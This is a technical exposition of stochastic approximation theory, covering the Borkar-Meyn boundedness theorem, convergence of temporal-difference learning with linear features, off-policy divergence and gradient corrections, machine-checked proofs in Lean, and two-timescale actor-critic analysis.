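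A nonlinear scalar example is h(x) = 3 tanh(x) − x, which has zeros at 0 and at about ±2.98. Since tanh stays between −1 and 1, h_r(x) = (3/r) tanh(rx) − x tends to h_∞(x) = −x as r → ∞, so the iterates are bounded. By Benaïm's limit set theorem, they converge to one of the three zeros. Vidyasagar lists a unique zero of h among the theorem's hypotheses, but Borkar and Meyn use uniqueness only for Theorem 2.2. Their boundedness result holds without it, and so provides the boundedness that Benaïm's theorem requires even when h has several zeros.

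Their main nonlinear application is Q-learning, which estimates the long-run cost of each action in each state. Its mean field contains the immediate costs and a minimum over the next actions. Rescaling removes the costs but keeps the minimum, because multiplying a list of numbers by r multiplies its minimum by r. The rescaled field is a discounted average of these minima minus the current estimate. The averaging map shrinks the largest componentwise difference between any two inputs, which makes the origin stable. Borkar and Meyn used the same method to give the first convergence proof for asynchronous Q-learning under the average-cost criterion.

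### Why large iterates shrink

The proof cuts algorithmic time into blocks of length about T, as before. Suppose a block starts at iteration m, and let r be the larger of 1 and |x(m)|. Dividing every iterate in the block by r gives x̃(n) = x(n)/r, which satisfies

x̃(n+1) = x̃(n) + a(n)[h_r(x̃(n)) + M(n+1)/r].

The rescaled iterate starts the block with size at most 1. By A2 and r ≥ 1, the rescaled noise has conditional variance at most K(1 + |x̃(n)|²). Over a block of fixed length, the mean square of x̃(n) is at most a constant that is the same for every block, so the rescaled noise has bounded variance too. This bound does not assume that the original iterates are bounded. The original noise may still grow, but only in proportion to r. The martingale argument then applies, and x̃ follows the solution of dx/dt = h_r(x) more and more closely in later blocks.

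That solution shrinks when r is large. The function h_∞ satisfies h_∞(cx) = c·h_∞(x) for every c > 0, so multiplying a solution of its ODE by c gives another solution. If every solution that starts in a small ball around the origin halves its distance to the origin within a fixed time, then so does every other solution. Local asymptotic stability therefore implies global exponential stability for this equation. Since h_r is close to h_∞ for large r, there are a T and an R such that, for every r ≥ R, every solution of dx/dt = h_r(x) that starts in the unit ball has norm at most 1/4 from time T to time T + 1.

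In sufficiently late blocks the gap between x̃ and the solution is also at most 1/4. If the next block starts at iteration m′, then

|x(m′)| ≤ ½|x(m)| whenever |x(m)| ≥ R.

If R is 100, an iterate of size one million falls below R within 14 such blocks. From below R, the iterates can grow only by a bounded factor during one block before the halving resumes. They also stay finite during the finitely many early blocks, so the whole run is bounded.

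For h(x) = 3 tanh(x) − x, a rescaled solution starting in the unit interval has size at most e^(−t) + 3/r, so T = 2 and R = 27 are enough. In the linear example, solutions of dx/dt = Ax can grow to about 3.7 times their initial size before they shrink, and they are reliably below a quarter of it only after about 5.4 units of time. This is why the argument requires a decrease only after a fixed time, rather than at every moment.

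### Where the rescaled equation gives no answer

The condition on h_∞ is sufficient but not necessary. For h(x) = −tanh(x), the average update never exceeds 1 in size, so h_∞ = 0. The solutions of dx/dt = 0 are constant, so A1 fails and the theorem does not apply. Gladyshev's older theorem covers this case, because the field points towards zero everywhere and the squared distance serves as V. One of Vidyasagar's theorems does not need h_∞. It assumes instead that x* is globally exponentially stable and that the second derivatives of h decay at least as fast as 1/|x − x*|. He constructs the Lyapunov function from these assumptions, so the user does not have to find one.

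A1 can also fail because the limit does not exist. For h(x) = −x[2 + sin(ln(1 + |x|))], the ratio h_r(x)/x oscillates between −1 and −3 as r grows, for any x ≠ 0. Borkar and Meyn allow for this with a weaker condition, which requires a T and an R such that, for all r ≥ R, every solution of dx/dt = h_r(x) that starts at size 1 has size at most 1/2 from time T on. In this example, T = ln 2 works for every r.

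*A Generalization of the Borkar-Meyn Theorem for Stochastic Recursive Inclusions* (2015) extends the theorem to recursions in which h(x) is a set of possible directions, which allows for discontinuous updates. *Stochastic Recursive Inclusions under Biased Perturbations* (2026) proves that the iterates remain bounded even when the direction has a persistent error of size up to ε. This is plausible because rescaling divides the error by r, reducing it to at most ε/r. The bias can still move the point that the iterates approach.

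### Markovian noise

Assumption A2 keeps the theorem from applying to most of reinforcement learning. In the Q-learning algorithm that Borkar and Meyn analysed, a simulator draws a fresh next state for every state and action at each iteration, so the noise has mean zero given the past. TD(0) on a single trajectory does not meet this condition. For example, with one feature φ and γ = 0.9, a transition from a state with φ = 1 to a state with φ = 2 multiplies the weight by 1 + 0.8a(n), ignoring the reward term. If the chain makes many such transitions in a short time, the weight grows for a while, even if the average update over all transitions shrinks it.

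Ramaswamy and Bhatnagar's 2018 extension requires the rescaled dynamics to be stable under the worst possible sequence of chain states. Liu and colleagues know of no standard reinforcement learning algorithm to which it applies. For linear updates A(y)x + b(y), the usual sufficient condition is that xᵀA(y)x ≤ −η|x|² for all x and y, with some η > 0. TD(0) cannot satisfy this condition with two or more features. Its matrix for a single transition is −φ(s)[φ(s) − γφ(s′)]ᵀ, so xᵀA(y)x is zero for any nonzero weight vector x perpendicular to φ(s), and only the average of these matrices can be negative definite.

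Borkar, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The ODE Method for Asymptotic Statistics in Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning*, require stability only of the averaged equation dx/dt = h_∞(x) and put the extra condition on the chain. There must be a function v ≥ 1 of the chain's state such that

E[v(Y(n+1)) − v(Y(n)) | Y(n) = y] ≤ −δv(y) + b·1{y ∈ C},

with δ > 0 and b finite. Outside the set C, v falls by at least the fraction δ per step in expectation, so the chain cannot stay away for long. C is a small set in the technical sense: from anywhere inside it, the distributions of the chain some fixed number of steps later have a common part. Together with aperiodicity this drift condition makes the chain approach its stationary distribution at a geometric rate.

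The updates must also not be too sensitive to x in rare states, so L(y)⁸ may be at most a constant times v(y), where L(y) is the Lipschitz constant of H(x, y) in x. The proof uses the Poisson equation to decompose the noise and then applies the Borkar-Meyn rescaling. A stronger drift condition also gives bounded fourth moments and a central limit theorem.

Bounded iterates on almost every run need not be moderate in size. Borkar and colleagues give an example in which Q(n) is the length of a queue with long-run mean η, W(n) is independent standard Gaussian noise, and

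x(n+1) = x(n) + (1/(n+1))[(Q(n+1) − η − 1)x(n) + W(n+1)].

The mean field is −x, the drift condition holds, and the iterates converge to zero with probability one. But whenever the queue is longer than η + 1, the update enlarges x. If the ratio of arrivals to services exceeds 1/2, long queues are frequent enough that E[x(n)²] tends to infinity. In simulations with a ratio of 6/7 and 100,000 steps, the error multiplied by √n exceeded 10²⁰ in about a fifth of the runs. The theorem still guarantees that such runs converge with probability one if continued, but stopping at 100,000 steps would leave a very large error.

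### Eligibility traces and laws of large numbers

Many TD methods use an eligibility trace, a decaying sum of past features that lets one reward adjust the estimates for several earlier states. In off-policy learning, where the data come from a different policy than the one being evaluated, each step also multiplies the trace by ρ, the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for the chosen action. Suppose the only feature is the constant 1, the trace decays by a factor of 0.9 per step, and the evaluated policy always takes an action that the data-generating policy takes half the time. Then ρ is 2 or 0 with equal probability. When ρ is 2, the trace is multiplied by 1.8 and then increased by 1, and when ρ is 0, it resets to 1. After k growth steps in a row, which have probability 2^(−k), the trace is of order 1.8^k. Its long-run mean is 10, but its long-run second moment is infinite because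 1.8²/2 is greater than 1.

A chain that includes this trace cannot meet the conditions of Borkar and colleagues. Their drift condition implies that v has a finite stationary mean, and so L(y)⁸ must have one too. Here L is proportional to the trace, and even L² has an infinite mean. Liu and colleagues show that, under the same drift condition, the second power suffices in place of the eighth and aperiodicity is not needed. Because this weaker condition still excludes the trace, they used a different approach for traces.

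They assume instead that averages along the chain settle down. For each fixed x, and with probability one,

a(n) Σ [H(x, Y(i)) − h(x)] → 0,

where the sum runs from i = 1 to n, and the corresponding statement must hold for L(y). With steps of order 1/n this is the strong law of large numbers, which needs only a finite mean and which Huizhen Yu had already proved for off-policy traces. The law controls the noise within a block as well. If the average over the first m samples and the average over the first 3m are both close to the mean, so is the average over the 2m samples in between. During a short enough stretch of algorithmic time the rescaled iterate barely moves, and a law for fixed x is therefore sufficient.

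Under these weaker assumptions, Liu and colleagues argue by contradiction instead of showing that the rescaled iterates track the ODE in every block. If the sizes r at the starts of the blocks were unbounded, one could select infinitely many blocks along which r tends to infinity, each followed by a block that starts at a larger size. The rescaled paths in the selected blocks are bounded and cannot change abruptly, so by the Arzelà-Ascoli theorem some subsequence of them converges uniformly. The limit solves dx/dt = h_∞(x), so it shrinks over a block of suitable length. Some selected block must then be followed by one that starts at a size no larger than its own, which contradicts how the blocks were selected.

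All three boundedness theorems require a stable origin for dx/dt = h_∞(x). Their other assumptions differ as follows.

| | Borkar and Meyn | Borkar and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Martingale differences | Markov chain with a drift condition | Markov chain with a unique stationary distribution and converging averages |
| Growth of the update | Noise variance at most quadratic in x | L⁸ at most a multiple of v | L has a finite mean |
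| Rescaling | h_r converges to h_∞ | h_r converges to h_∞ | H_r − H_∞ is a factor depending only on r, which tends to zero, times a function of x and y |
| Steps | Infinite sum, finite sum of squares | The same, and 1/a(n+1) − 1/a(n) has a finite limit | Decreasing to zero with an infinite sum; of order 1/n if only the law of large numbers is available |

The last entry is restrictive. For steps of order n^(−β) with β between 1/2 and 1, Liu and colleagues rely on the law of the iterated logarithm, which limits the accumulated deviations to order √(n log log n). It is not known whether off-policy traces satisfy this law, so the convergence proofs for algorithms with such traces use steps of order 1/n.

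The new theorem covers GTD(λ), a gradient-based TD method for off-policy data that updates two weight vectors together. In the simplest case, its averaged matrix A has rows (−1, −1) and (1, 0). The eigenvalues are about −0.5 ± 0.87i, so A is Hurwitz, but it is not negative definite, because xᵀAx is zero for x = (0, 1). Earlier boundedness theorems for linear recursions with Markovian noise required negative definiteness. Yu's previous analysis of GTD(λ) used projection or regularisation, which shifted the limit point. Liu and colleagues proved convergence to the intended solution without either, provided that the matrix of the underlying TD equation is invertible. Mahadevan, Chen and colleagues (2026) have since proved boundedness without projection for pairs of recursions in which one step size shrinks faster than the other, in *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations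 with Applications in Reinforcement Learning*.

### Noise with memory and noise with heavy tails

Some driving processes are not Markov chains, for instance when the learner sees only features of the true state. Borkar showed in earlier work that a recursion with stationary noise of this kind behaves, up to a vanishing error, like one driven by a Markov chain with the same distribution of consecutive pairs. His 2026 paper treats processes that can settle permanently into one of several regimes, so that each run follows an ODE averaged over its own regime. A rescaling condition for boundedness would then have to hold in every regime separately, though the paper gives no new criterion. For example, if one regime has mean field x and another −3x, and each occurs in half the runs, the overall average −x gives a stable ODE, but the runs in the first regime diverge.

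The condition Σ a(n)² < ∞ is suited to noise with a finite variance. Suppose that the noise at iteration n ≥ 1 is +n^(1/p) or −n^(1/p), each with probability 1/(2n), and 0 otherwise, independently of the past. Its p-th absolute moment is always 1. With steps n^(−ξ) and ξ ≤ 1/p, every nonzero noise term moves the iterate by at least 1. Because the sum of 1/n diverges, such jumps occur infinitely often on almost every run, so the iterates cannot converge, however strongly the mean field contracts.

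Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Almost Sure Convergence of Nonlinear Stochastic Approximation*, prove that this boundary is exact for polynomial steps. If the p-th moment of the noise, for some p > 1, grows at most like the p-th power of the distance to x*, then nonincreasing steps with Σ a(n) = ∞ and Σ a(n)^p < ∞ guarantee convergence with probability one. When p = 1.5, the variance may be infinite, and ξ must exceed 2/3. When p = 4, steps of n^(−0.3) meet the condition, although the sums of their squares and cubes are infinite.

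In exchange, Nguyen and colleagues ensure boundedness the older way, by requiring a smooth Lyapunov function that lies between two multiples of the squared distance to x* and decreases along the ODE at a rate at least proportional to its own value. They also assume the noise has mean zero given the past, so the result does not extend to TD(0) on a single trajectory.

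## Temporal difference learning with linear features, 1997 onward

Whether TD(0) with linear features converges depends on a single matrix. For a fixed policy, averaging the update over the stationary distribution d of the policy's chain gives the limiting ODE

dw/dt = Aw + b, with A = E[φ(s)(γφ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀ] and b = E[rφ(s)].

This A is minus the matrix in the earlier formula h(w) = b − Aw, so stability now requires eigenvalues with negative real parts.

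Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that the ODE is stable and that the weights converge with probability one. Most earlier proofs covered only tables, with one weight per state, and relied on the fact that applying the Bellman equation's right-hand side to two value tables shrinks the largest difference between them. With fewer weights than states, the algorithm can only approximate that right-hand side within the span of the features, and this approximation may enlarge the largest difference again. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy therefore measured differences by a mean square weighted by d.

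### Stability under the policy's own distribution

Take any weight vector w and let v(s) = φ(s)ᵀw be the values it assigns. Multiplying A by w on both sides gives

wᵀAw = γE[v(s)v(s′)] − E[v(s)²].

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, E[v(s)v(s′)] is at most the square root of E[v(s)²]·E[v(s′)²]. Because d is stationary, s′ has the same distribution as s, so these two expectations are equal. Therefore

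wᵀAw ≤ −(1 − γ)E[v(s)²].

The right-hand side is negative unless v is zero in every state that the chain keeps visiting. If the features are linearly independent, v = 0 only when w = 0, so A is negative definite. The ODE then has a single equilibrium, w* = −A⁻¹b, and the squared distance |w − w*|² decreases along every other solution.

*An Emphatic Approach to the Problem of Off-policy Temporal-Difference Learning* (Sutton, Mahmood and White, 2015) gives another proof, which goes back to Sutton's 1988 paper. Let P be the matrix of transition probabilities, D the diagonal matrix with entries d(s), and Φ the matrix with rows φ(s)ᵀ. Then A = −ΦᵀD(I − γP)Φ. The matrix D(I − γP) has positive diagonal entries and no positive entries elsewhere. Its row sums are (1 − γ)d(s), and its column sums are the same because dᵀP = dᵀ. When we add the matrix to its transpose, each diagonal entry is therefore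 larger than the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row, so the result is positive definite. This proof also uses stationarity, but only for the column sums.

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy deduced the algorithm's convergence from that of the ODE, using a theorem of Benveniste, Métivier and Priouret for recursions with Markovian noise. With finitely many states, their convergence result requires a chain that can reach every state from every other, linearly independent features, and nonincreasing steps that satisfy the two classical conditions. They also assumed that the chain is aperiodic, but remarked that their proof does not need this. For infinitely many states, they added conditions on how quickly the chain approaches its steady state and how fast the features grow.

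### The limit is not the true value function

The equation Aw* + b = 0 makes the average Bellman error, weighted by d and by any one feature, equal to zero, but it does not guarantee that the Bellman equation holds in every state. Let (Tv)(s) = E[r + γv(s′) | s], and let Π map a function of the state to its closest approximation in the span of the features, under the norm given by ‖v‖² = Σ d(s)v(s)². The limiting estimate v* = Φw* then satisfies the projected Bellman equation v* = ΠTv*, while the true value function V satisfies V = TV.

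The distance between them follows in two steps. Since v* − ΠV = Π(Tv* − TV), and neither Π nor averaging over next states enlarges the norm, ‖v* − ΠV‖ ≤ γ‖v* − V‖. The difference V − ΠV is perpendicular to every combination of features, so Pythagoras' theorem gives ‖v* − V‖² = ‖v* − ΠV‖² + ‖ΠV − V‖². Combining the two,

‖v* − V‖ ≤ ‖ΠV − V‖ / √(1 − γ²).

The main 1997 theorem has the weaker factor 1/(1 − γ), and a footnote credits the improvement to V. Papavassiliou. At γ = 0.99, the weaker factor is 100 and the improved one is about 7.1. Under either bound, TD(0) converges to V if some choice of weights reproduces V exactly.

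If no weights reproduce the true values exactly, an error remains however long the algorithm runs. Suppose a two-state chain stays in its current state with probability 0.9, and γ = 0.9. Each step from the first state gives a reward of 1, and each step from the second gives 0. The single feature equals 1 in the first state and 2 in the second. The true values are about 6.79 and 3.21. TD(0) converges to w* ≈ 1.69, which gives estimates of 1.69 and 3.39. The weight that minimizes the root-mean-square error is 2.64. That error is 3.60 at the TD limit and 3.28 at the best weight, so most of the error here comes from the feature. Both weights also wrongly rank the second state above the first.

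The theorem also covers TD(λ), which uses an eligibility trace that decays by a factor of γλ per step. The weaker factor becomes (1 − λγ)/(1 − γ), which equals 1 at λ = 1. At γ = 0.99, it falls from 100 to 10.9 as λ rises from 0 to 0.9. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy inferred that larger λ probably gives more accurate limits, but noted that experiments often showed faster convergence with λ below 1. Their theorem cannot settle that trade-off because it does not bound the error after n steps.

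### Divergence when the data come from another policy

Off-policy learning breaks the link between the sampling distribution and the transitions. Consider two states with a single feature, equal to 1 in the first and 2 in the second. Under the policy to be evaluated, both states lead to the second, and all rewards are zero. The true values are zero, and w = 0 represents them exactly. An update from the first state has direction

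(2γw − w)·1 = (2γ − 1)w,

and an update from the second has direction

(2γw − 2w)·2 = −4(1 − γ)w.

If the two states are updated equally often, their updates sum to (6γ − 5)w, and averaging them gives the ODE dw/dt = (3γ − 2.5)w. Its solutions shrink to zero for γ below 5/6 and grow exponentially above it. At γ = 0.9, the growth rate is 0.2.

The noisy recursion does the same. Suppose each update picks one of the two states at random, independently of the past. It then multiplies the weight by 1 + a(n)c(n), where c(n) is either 2γ − 1 or −4(1 − γ). If the steps are small enough to keep these factors positive, the logarithm of |w(n)| differs from the sum of a(k)c(k) by a bounded amount, because the squared steps have a finite sum. The random part of that sum converges by the martingale argument, and its mean part is (3γ − 2.5) times the algorithmic time. When γ is above 5/6, the weight therefore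 diverges with probability one from every nonzero start. Pemantle's theorem on unstable equilibria does not apply here because the noise is proportional to w, so a direct argument is necessary.

Divergence can be slow enough to be hard to notice. With step sizes of 1/(n+1) and γ = 0.9, the weight grows roughly like n^0.2, so apart from a random factor, it grows by a factor of about 16 over a million iterations. With a constant step size of 0.1, its expected value doubles about every 35 updates.

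Sutton and colleagues obtain this sampling from an actual trajectory. The learner moves left or right with equal probability while evaluating the policy that always moves right. The ratio ρ of the two policies' probabilities is 2 for a move right and 0 for a move left. Multiplying each update by ρ corrects the transitions but not how often the learner visits each state. With w = 10, a step of 0.1 and γ = 0.9, a move right from the first state adds 1.6 to the weight and a move right from the second subtracts 0.8. If the learner followed the policy it was evaluating, it would stay in the second state, where every update lowers the weight, and the ODE would be dw/dt = −0.4w.

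The example generalizes. In a shorter conference paper, *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy report that for any stationary distribution and any different sampling distribution, there are a chain with that stationary distribution and a set of features for which TD(0) diverges when the discount factor is close enough to 1.

Nonlinear estimates can diverge even on the policy's own data. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy constructed a three-state chain with zero rewards, where a single parameter moves the vector of estimated values along an outward spiral. The average update moves the estimates further out along the spiral, although the true values are zero. They called the construction "somewhat contrived" and left open whether neural networks could behave the same way.

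### Gradient corrections

In the off-policy example, Aw + b = 0 still has the right solution, but the ODE moves away from it. Sutton, Maei and Szepesvári (2008), in *A Convergent O(n) Temporal-difference Algorithm for Off-policy Learning*, proposed to minimise the squared length of the expected update, |Aw + b|². Following half its negative gradient gives

dw/dt = −Aᵀ(Aw + b).

The matrix −AᵀA is negative definite whenever A is invertible, whatever the signs of A's eigenvalues.

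The difficulty is to estimate this direction from data. It is a product of two expectations, and using the same transition for both factors would give a biased estimate. Their method, gradient temporal difference learning (GTD), keeps a running estimate u of Aw + b in a second vector:

u ← u + β[δφ(s) − u],

w ← w + α[φ(s) − γφ(s′)]φ(s)ᵀu.

Here δ is the temporal difference, α and β are step sizes, and off-policy data require the ratio ρ as before. *Gaussian Approximation for Two-Timescale Linear Stochastic Approximation* (2025) treats the pair as a two-timescale linear recursion, with larger steps for u. But equal steps also give a stable ODE, dw/dt = −Aᵀu and du/dt = Aw + b − u. Along its solutions, the derivative of |w − w*|² + |u|² is −2|u|², because the cross terms cancel. A solution can stay at u = 0 only if Aw + b = 0, so every solution tends to w = w* and u = 0. The combined matrix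 is therefore Hurwitz, as the boundedness theorem of Liu and colleagues requires.

A year later, Sutton, Maei and colleagues, in *Fast Gradient-Descent Methods for Temporal-Difference Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, introduced two faster variants, GTD2 and TDC (TD with gradient correction). They minimise the squared error in the projected Bellman equation, which is (Aw + b)ᵀC⁻¹(Aw + b) with C = E[φ(s)φ(s)ᵀ]. The second vector now learns to predict δ from the features, so for fixed w it tends to u = C⁻¹(Aw + b). The TDC update for w is

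w ← w + α[δφ(s) − γφ(s′)φ(s)ᵀu].

The first term is ordinary TD(0) and the second is the correction. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Gradient Eligibility Traces* (2025) describes how GTD2 replaces δ in the first term with its prediction φ(s)ᵀu. If u has reached its limit, both methods have the same average direction, −AᵀC⁻¹(Aw + b). For TDC, this follows from E[γφ(s′)φ(s)ᵀ] = Aᵀ + C, so the correction cancels the unstable TD term. If A is invertible, the resulting ODE is stable and its solutions converge to w*.

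In the example at γ = 0.9, A = 0.2 and C = 2.5, so the rate changes from +0.2 to −0.2²/2.5 = −0.016, which is stable but very slow. With steps of 1/(n+1) for w, the weight shrinks like n^(−0.016), so halving it requires multiplying the number of iterations by about 6 × 10¹⁸. Steps of 50/(n+1) would give n^(−0.8), and the convergence theorem holds for both step sizes.

A stable ODE also does not guarantee a good limit. Suppose the transition from the first state now gives a reward of 1. The true values become 1 and 0, and the best weight is 0.2 if the two states count equally. At γ = 0.9, however, w* = −0.5/0.2 = −2.5, so GTD and TDC converge to estimates of −2.5 and −5. Their root-mean-square error is 4.3, compared with 0.63 for the best weight. At γ = 0.84, A is 0.02 and w* is −25. The bound on the distance to V fails here because averaging over next states can increase the norm if d is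 not stationary for the evaluated policy.

Another remedy, the emphatic TD method of Sutton and colleagues, changes the state weighting. It multiplies the update at step n by F(n), where F(n) = γρ(n−1)F(n−1) + 1 and ρ(n−1) is the previous step's ratio. This gives more weight to states that the evaluated policy would reach from recently visited ones. The column sums of the weighted matrix then equal the positive long-run frequencies of the visited states, so A is negative definite again. In the example, the first state gets weight 0.5 and the second 9.5, so the drift becomes −3.4w.

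Emphatic TD needs only one weight vector and one step size, but F can vary enormously. In this example, F is the trace from the previous section with mean 10 and infinite variance. Huizhen Yu nevertheless proved that emphatic TD converges with probability one in *On Convergence of Emphatic Temporal-Difference Learning* (2015).

Newer methods still use the same kind of proof. *Behavior-Induced Mirror-Prox Temporal-Difference Learning for Faster Off-Policy Prediction* (2026) shows that the combined matrix of its two weight vectors is Hurwitz, derives boundedness from this, and completes the proof with Benaïm's limit set theorem. It assumes martingale difference noise. Mahadevan and colleagues applied their results to TDC with eligibility traces and proved that it converges almost surely.

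### Redundant features and singular equations

Requiring independent features is restrictive in practice. Wang and Zhang (2024), in *Almost Sure Convergence of Linear Temporal Difference Learning with Arbitrary Features*, point out that nobody can guarantee independence when a neural network produces the features or observations arrive one at a time. Without independence, A is only negative semidefinite, and Aw + b = 0 may have infinitely many solutions. When the data come from the policy being evaluated, all these solutions give the same values in almost every state.

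Wang and Zhang proved that each solution of the ODE converges to one of these weight vectors, and that the starting point determines which one. They also showed that every bounded invariant set of the ODE contains only such vectors. The limit set theorem then implies that the estimated values converge with probability one. Their proof covers compact state spaces and requires no change to the algorithm. *Finite Sample Analysis of Linear Temporal Difference Learning with Arbitrary Features* (2025) adds mean-square convergence rates.

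They list it as an open question whether the weights w converge to a single point. For finitely many states, a change of coordinates shows that the weights do. Every TD(0) update adds a multiple of some feature vector φ(s) to w, so the component of w perpendicular to all feature vectors never changes, and it does not affect the values either. In an orthonormal basis for the span of the feature vectors, the rest of w follows TD(0) with independent features, so it converges by the 1997 theorem. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy had already remarked in the 1997 paper that independence is not essential, because redundant components can be eliminated.

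Off-policy data can make A singular even when the features are linearly independent. In the two-state example, this happens at γ = 5/6, where A = 0 and the average GTD2 and TDC updates also vanish. At this γ, Aw + b = 0 has no solution if the first state gives a nonzero reward.

Na and Lee (2026), in *R-GTD*, handle this case by allowing a small error in the projected Bellman equation and penalising it with a coefficient c. The new problem always has a unique solution,

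w = −(AᵀC⁻¹A + C/c)⁻¹AᵀC⁻¹b,

but for finite c it generally differs from w*. With a reward of 1 in the first state and γ = 0.9, a coefficient of about 156 gives −1.25 instead of −2.5. That happens to be closer to the best weight of 0.2, since the penalty pulls the weights towards zero. As c grows, the solution approaches w* if A is invertible.

### Machine-checked proofs

Convergence proofs of this kind have many details, and published ones have contained errors. Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, mentions an erratum that retracted a major result of a 2012 paper on off-policy actor-critic methods, and a gap in the first edition of Borkar's textbook that the second edition repaired. Zhang therefore wrote the first Lean 4 proofs that linear TD(0) and Q-learning converge almost surely on Markovian samples. Lean 4 is a language in which a computer checks every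 logical step.

The TD theorem assumes a finite, irreducible and aperiodic chain, linearly independent features, a reward that depends only on the current state, and step sizes of (n+2)^(−ν) with ν strictly between 2/3 and 1. Under these assumptions, the weights converge to w* with probability one. The Q-learning theorem uses the same step sizes and covers a table with one entry per state-action pair. It assumes that the learner follows a fixed policy that generates an irreducible and aperiodic chain of these pairs. For independent samples, Zhang verified both results for any step sizes that satisfy the two classical conditions.

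Zhang based these proofs on the Robbins-Siegmund theorem instead of the ODE method, because Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, contains few results about differential equations. For TD, the Lyapunov function is half the squared distance to w*, which decreases on average, again because A is negative definite. For Q-learning, the Lyapunov function replaces the Euclidean norm with a p-norm for large p, which approximates the largest componentwise error.

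The proof handles Markovian noise by tracking the weights only at selected iterations. Over the block between two consecutive selected iterations, the noise splits into a part with mean zero given the past and a small remainder. If β is the sum of the step sizes in a block, the remainder must be of order β², which requires β to be at least of order √a, where a is the step size at the start of the block. With step sizes of n^(−ν), the m-th block then has β of order m^(−ν/(2−ν)), and the sum of β² over all blocks is finite only if ν exceeds 2/3. The restriction therefore comes from the proof technique. The 1997 theorem also allows exponents between 1/2 and 2/3, and an exponent of 1.

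About 1,000 lines, a tenth of the project, prove one formula that is usually taken for granted in proofs on paper. The formula uses a power of the transition matrix to express the expected update several steps ahead, given the present state. Proving it in Lean first required constructing the probability space of infinite trajectories. Zhang expects gradient TD methods without traces to be easy to add, but did not formalise them. Full emphatic traces would require much more general Markov chains, and algorithms whose policy changes during learning would require major changes to the framework.

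## Actor-critic with linear features: what the two-timescale theorems establish

TD learning evaluates a fixed policy. An actor-critic method also improves the policy. Its critic estimates the value of the current policy, usually by TD learning, and its actor uses that estimate to choose the direction in which to update the policy parameters θ. The theorems for TD(0) do not cover this pair, because every change in θ also changes the weights to which the critic would converge. The usual remedy is to change θ much more slowly than the critic's weights.

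### Two recursions on different clocks

Vivek Borkar published the general theorem for this arrangement in 1997. In the form that Bhatnagar, Sutton and colleagues (2009), in *Natural Actor–Critic Algorithms*, give it, the theorem concerns the coupled recursions

x(n+1) = x(n) + a(n)[f(x(n), y(n)) + M₁(n+1)],

y(n+1) = y(n) + b(n)[g(x(n), y(n)) + M₂(n+1)].

The functions f and g are Lipschitz, M₁ and M₂ are martingale difference noise, and both step sequences satisfy the two classical conditions. The ratio b(n)/a(n) also tends to zero, so x is the fast variable and y is the slow one.

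There are now two algorithmic times, one that advances by a(n) per iteration and one that advances by b(n). On the fast clock, y moves at a speed proportional to b(n)/a(n), which vanishes. Over any fixed stretch of fast time, the pair therefore follows

dx/dt = f(x, y), dy/dt = 0.

Suppose that for every fixed y the first equation has a globally asymptotically stable equilibrium μ(y), and that μ is Lipschitz. Then x(n) − μ(y(n)) tends to zero. On the slow clock, x is practically at μ(y) all the time, so y follows

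dy/dt = g(μ(y), y).

If this equation has a globally asymptotically stable equilibrium y*, and if x(n) and y(n) stay bounded (again an assumption), then (x(n), y(n)) converges to (μ(y*), y*) with probability one.

For example, the step sizes a(n) = n^(−2/3) and b(n) = 1/n meet the conditions. After a million iterations, about 300 units of ODE time have passed on the fast timescale and about 14 on the slow one.

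Whether the iterates converge can depend on the timescale separation. Let f = 3y − x and g = 2y − x. Then μ(y) = 3y, and the slow equation is dy/dt = −y, which is stable. If b(n) is instead a fixed fraction c of a(n), the matrix of the joint ODE has trace 2c − 1 and determinant c, so the ODE is stable only if c is below 1/2. With equal steps, x lags too far behind 3y, and both variables spiral outwards. If b(n)/a(n) tends to zero, it eventually falls below any such threshold, so the user does not need to know the threshold.

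### The gradient as an inner product

Konda and Tsitsiklis (1999) proposed actor-critic algorithms of this type and identified the features the critic needs. Their 2003 paper, *On Actor-Critic Algorithms*, gives the full analysis. They minimise a long-run average cost, which is the same as maximising the average reward J(θ) with the signs reversed.

Let π(u|s) be the probability of action u in state s under the policy with parameters θ. Let Q(s, u) be the expected sum of the differences between later rewards and J(θ) when the learner takes action u in state s and then follows the policy. The score ψ(s, u) is the gradient of ln π(u|s) with respect to θ. All three depend on θ. A known formula gives the gradient of the average reward as

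∇J(θ) = Σ η(s, u)Q(s, u)ψ(s, u),

where η(s, u) is the long-run frequency of the pair (s, u). Konda and Tsitsiklis read this sum as an inner product. If ⟨f, g⟩ stands for Σ η(s, u)f(s, u)g(s, u), then the partial derivative of J with respect to the i-th parameter is ⟨Q, ψᵢ⟩.

The inner product of Q with ψᵢ depends only on the component of Q along ψᵢ. The critic therefore needs to learn only the projection of Q onto the span of the score components. This takes at most one number per policy parameter, while the full Q has one entry for each state-action pair.

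In a simple example, a machine is in good or poor condition each day, and earns 3 when good and nothing when poor. Servicing it costs 1 and puts it in good condition the next day. Without service, it is in poor condition the next day. The policy services the machine with probability p whatever its condition, and p rises smoothly with a single parameter θ, from near 0.05 to near 0.95. The machine is in good condition on a fraction p of days, so J = 3p − p = 2p.

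At p = 1/2, the values of Q are as follows.

| | No service | Service |
|---|---|---|
| Poor condition | −2.5 | −0.5 |
| Good condition | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The projection onto the score is +1 for servicing and −1 for not servicing, in either condition. It omits the difference of 3 between the rows, which today's action cannot change, and keeps the difference of 2 between the columns. The column difference is enough to give the correct gradient, 2p′, where p′ is the derivative of p with respect to θ.

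### Which features the critic needs

The critic estimates Q by wᵀφ(s, u), where the features φ may depend on θ. Konda and Tsitsiklis require the span of the features to contain every component of the score. Projecting Q onto this span therefore leaves its inner products with the scores unchanged. Sutton, McAllester, Singh and Mansour independently had the same idea in 1999, and features equal to the scores are now called compatible features.

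Some such condition is necessary because, if the features depended only on the state, the actor's average update would be zero however well the critic had learned. In each state the action probabilities sum to one, so their gradients sum to zero, and the average of wᵀφ(s)ψ(s, u) is therefore zero for every w.

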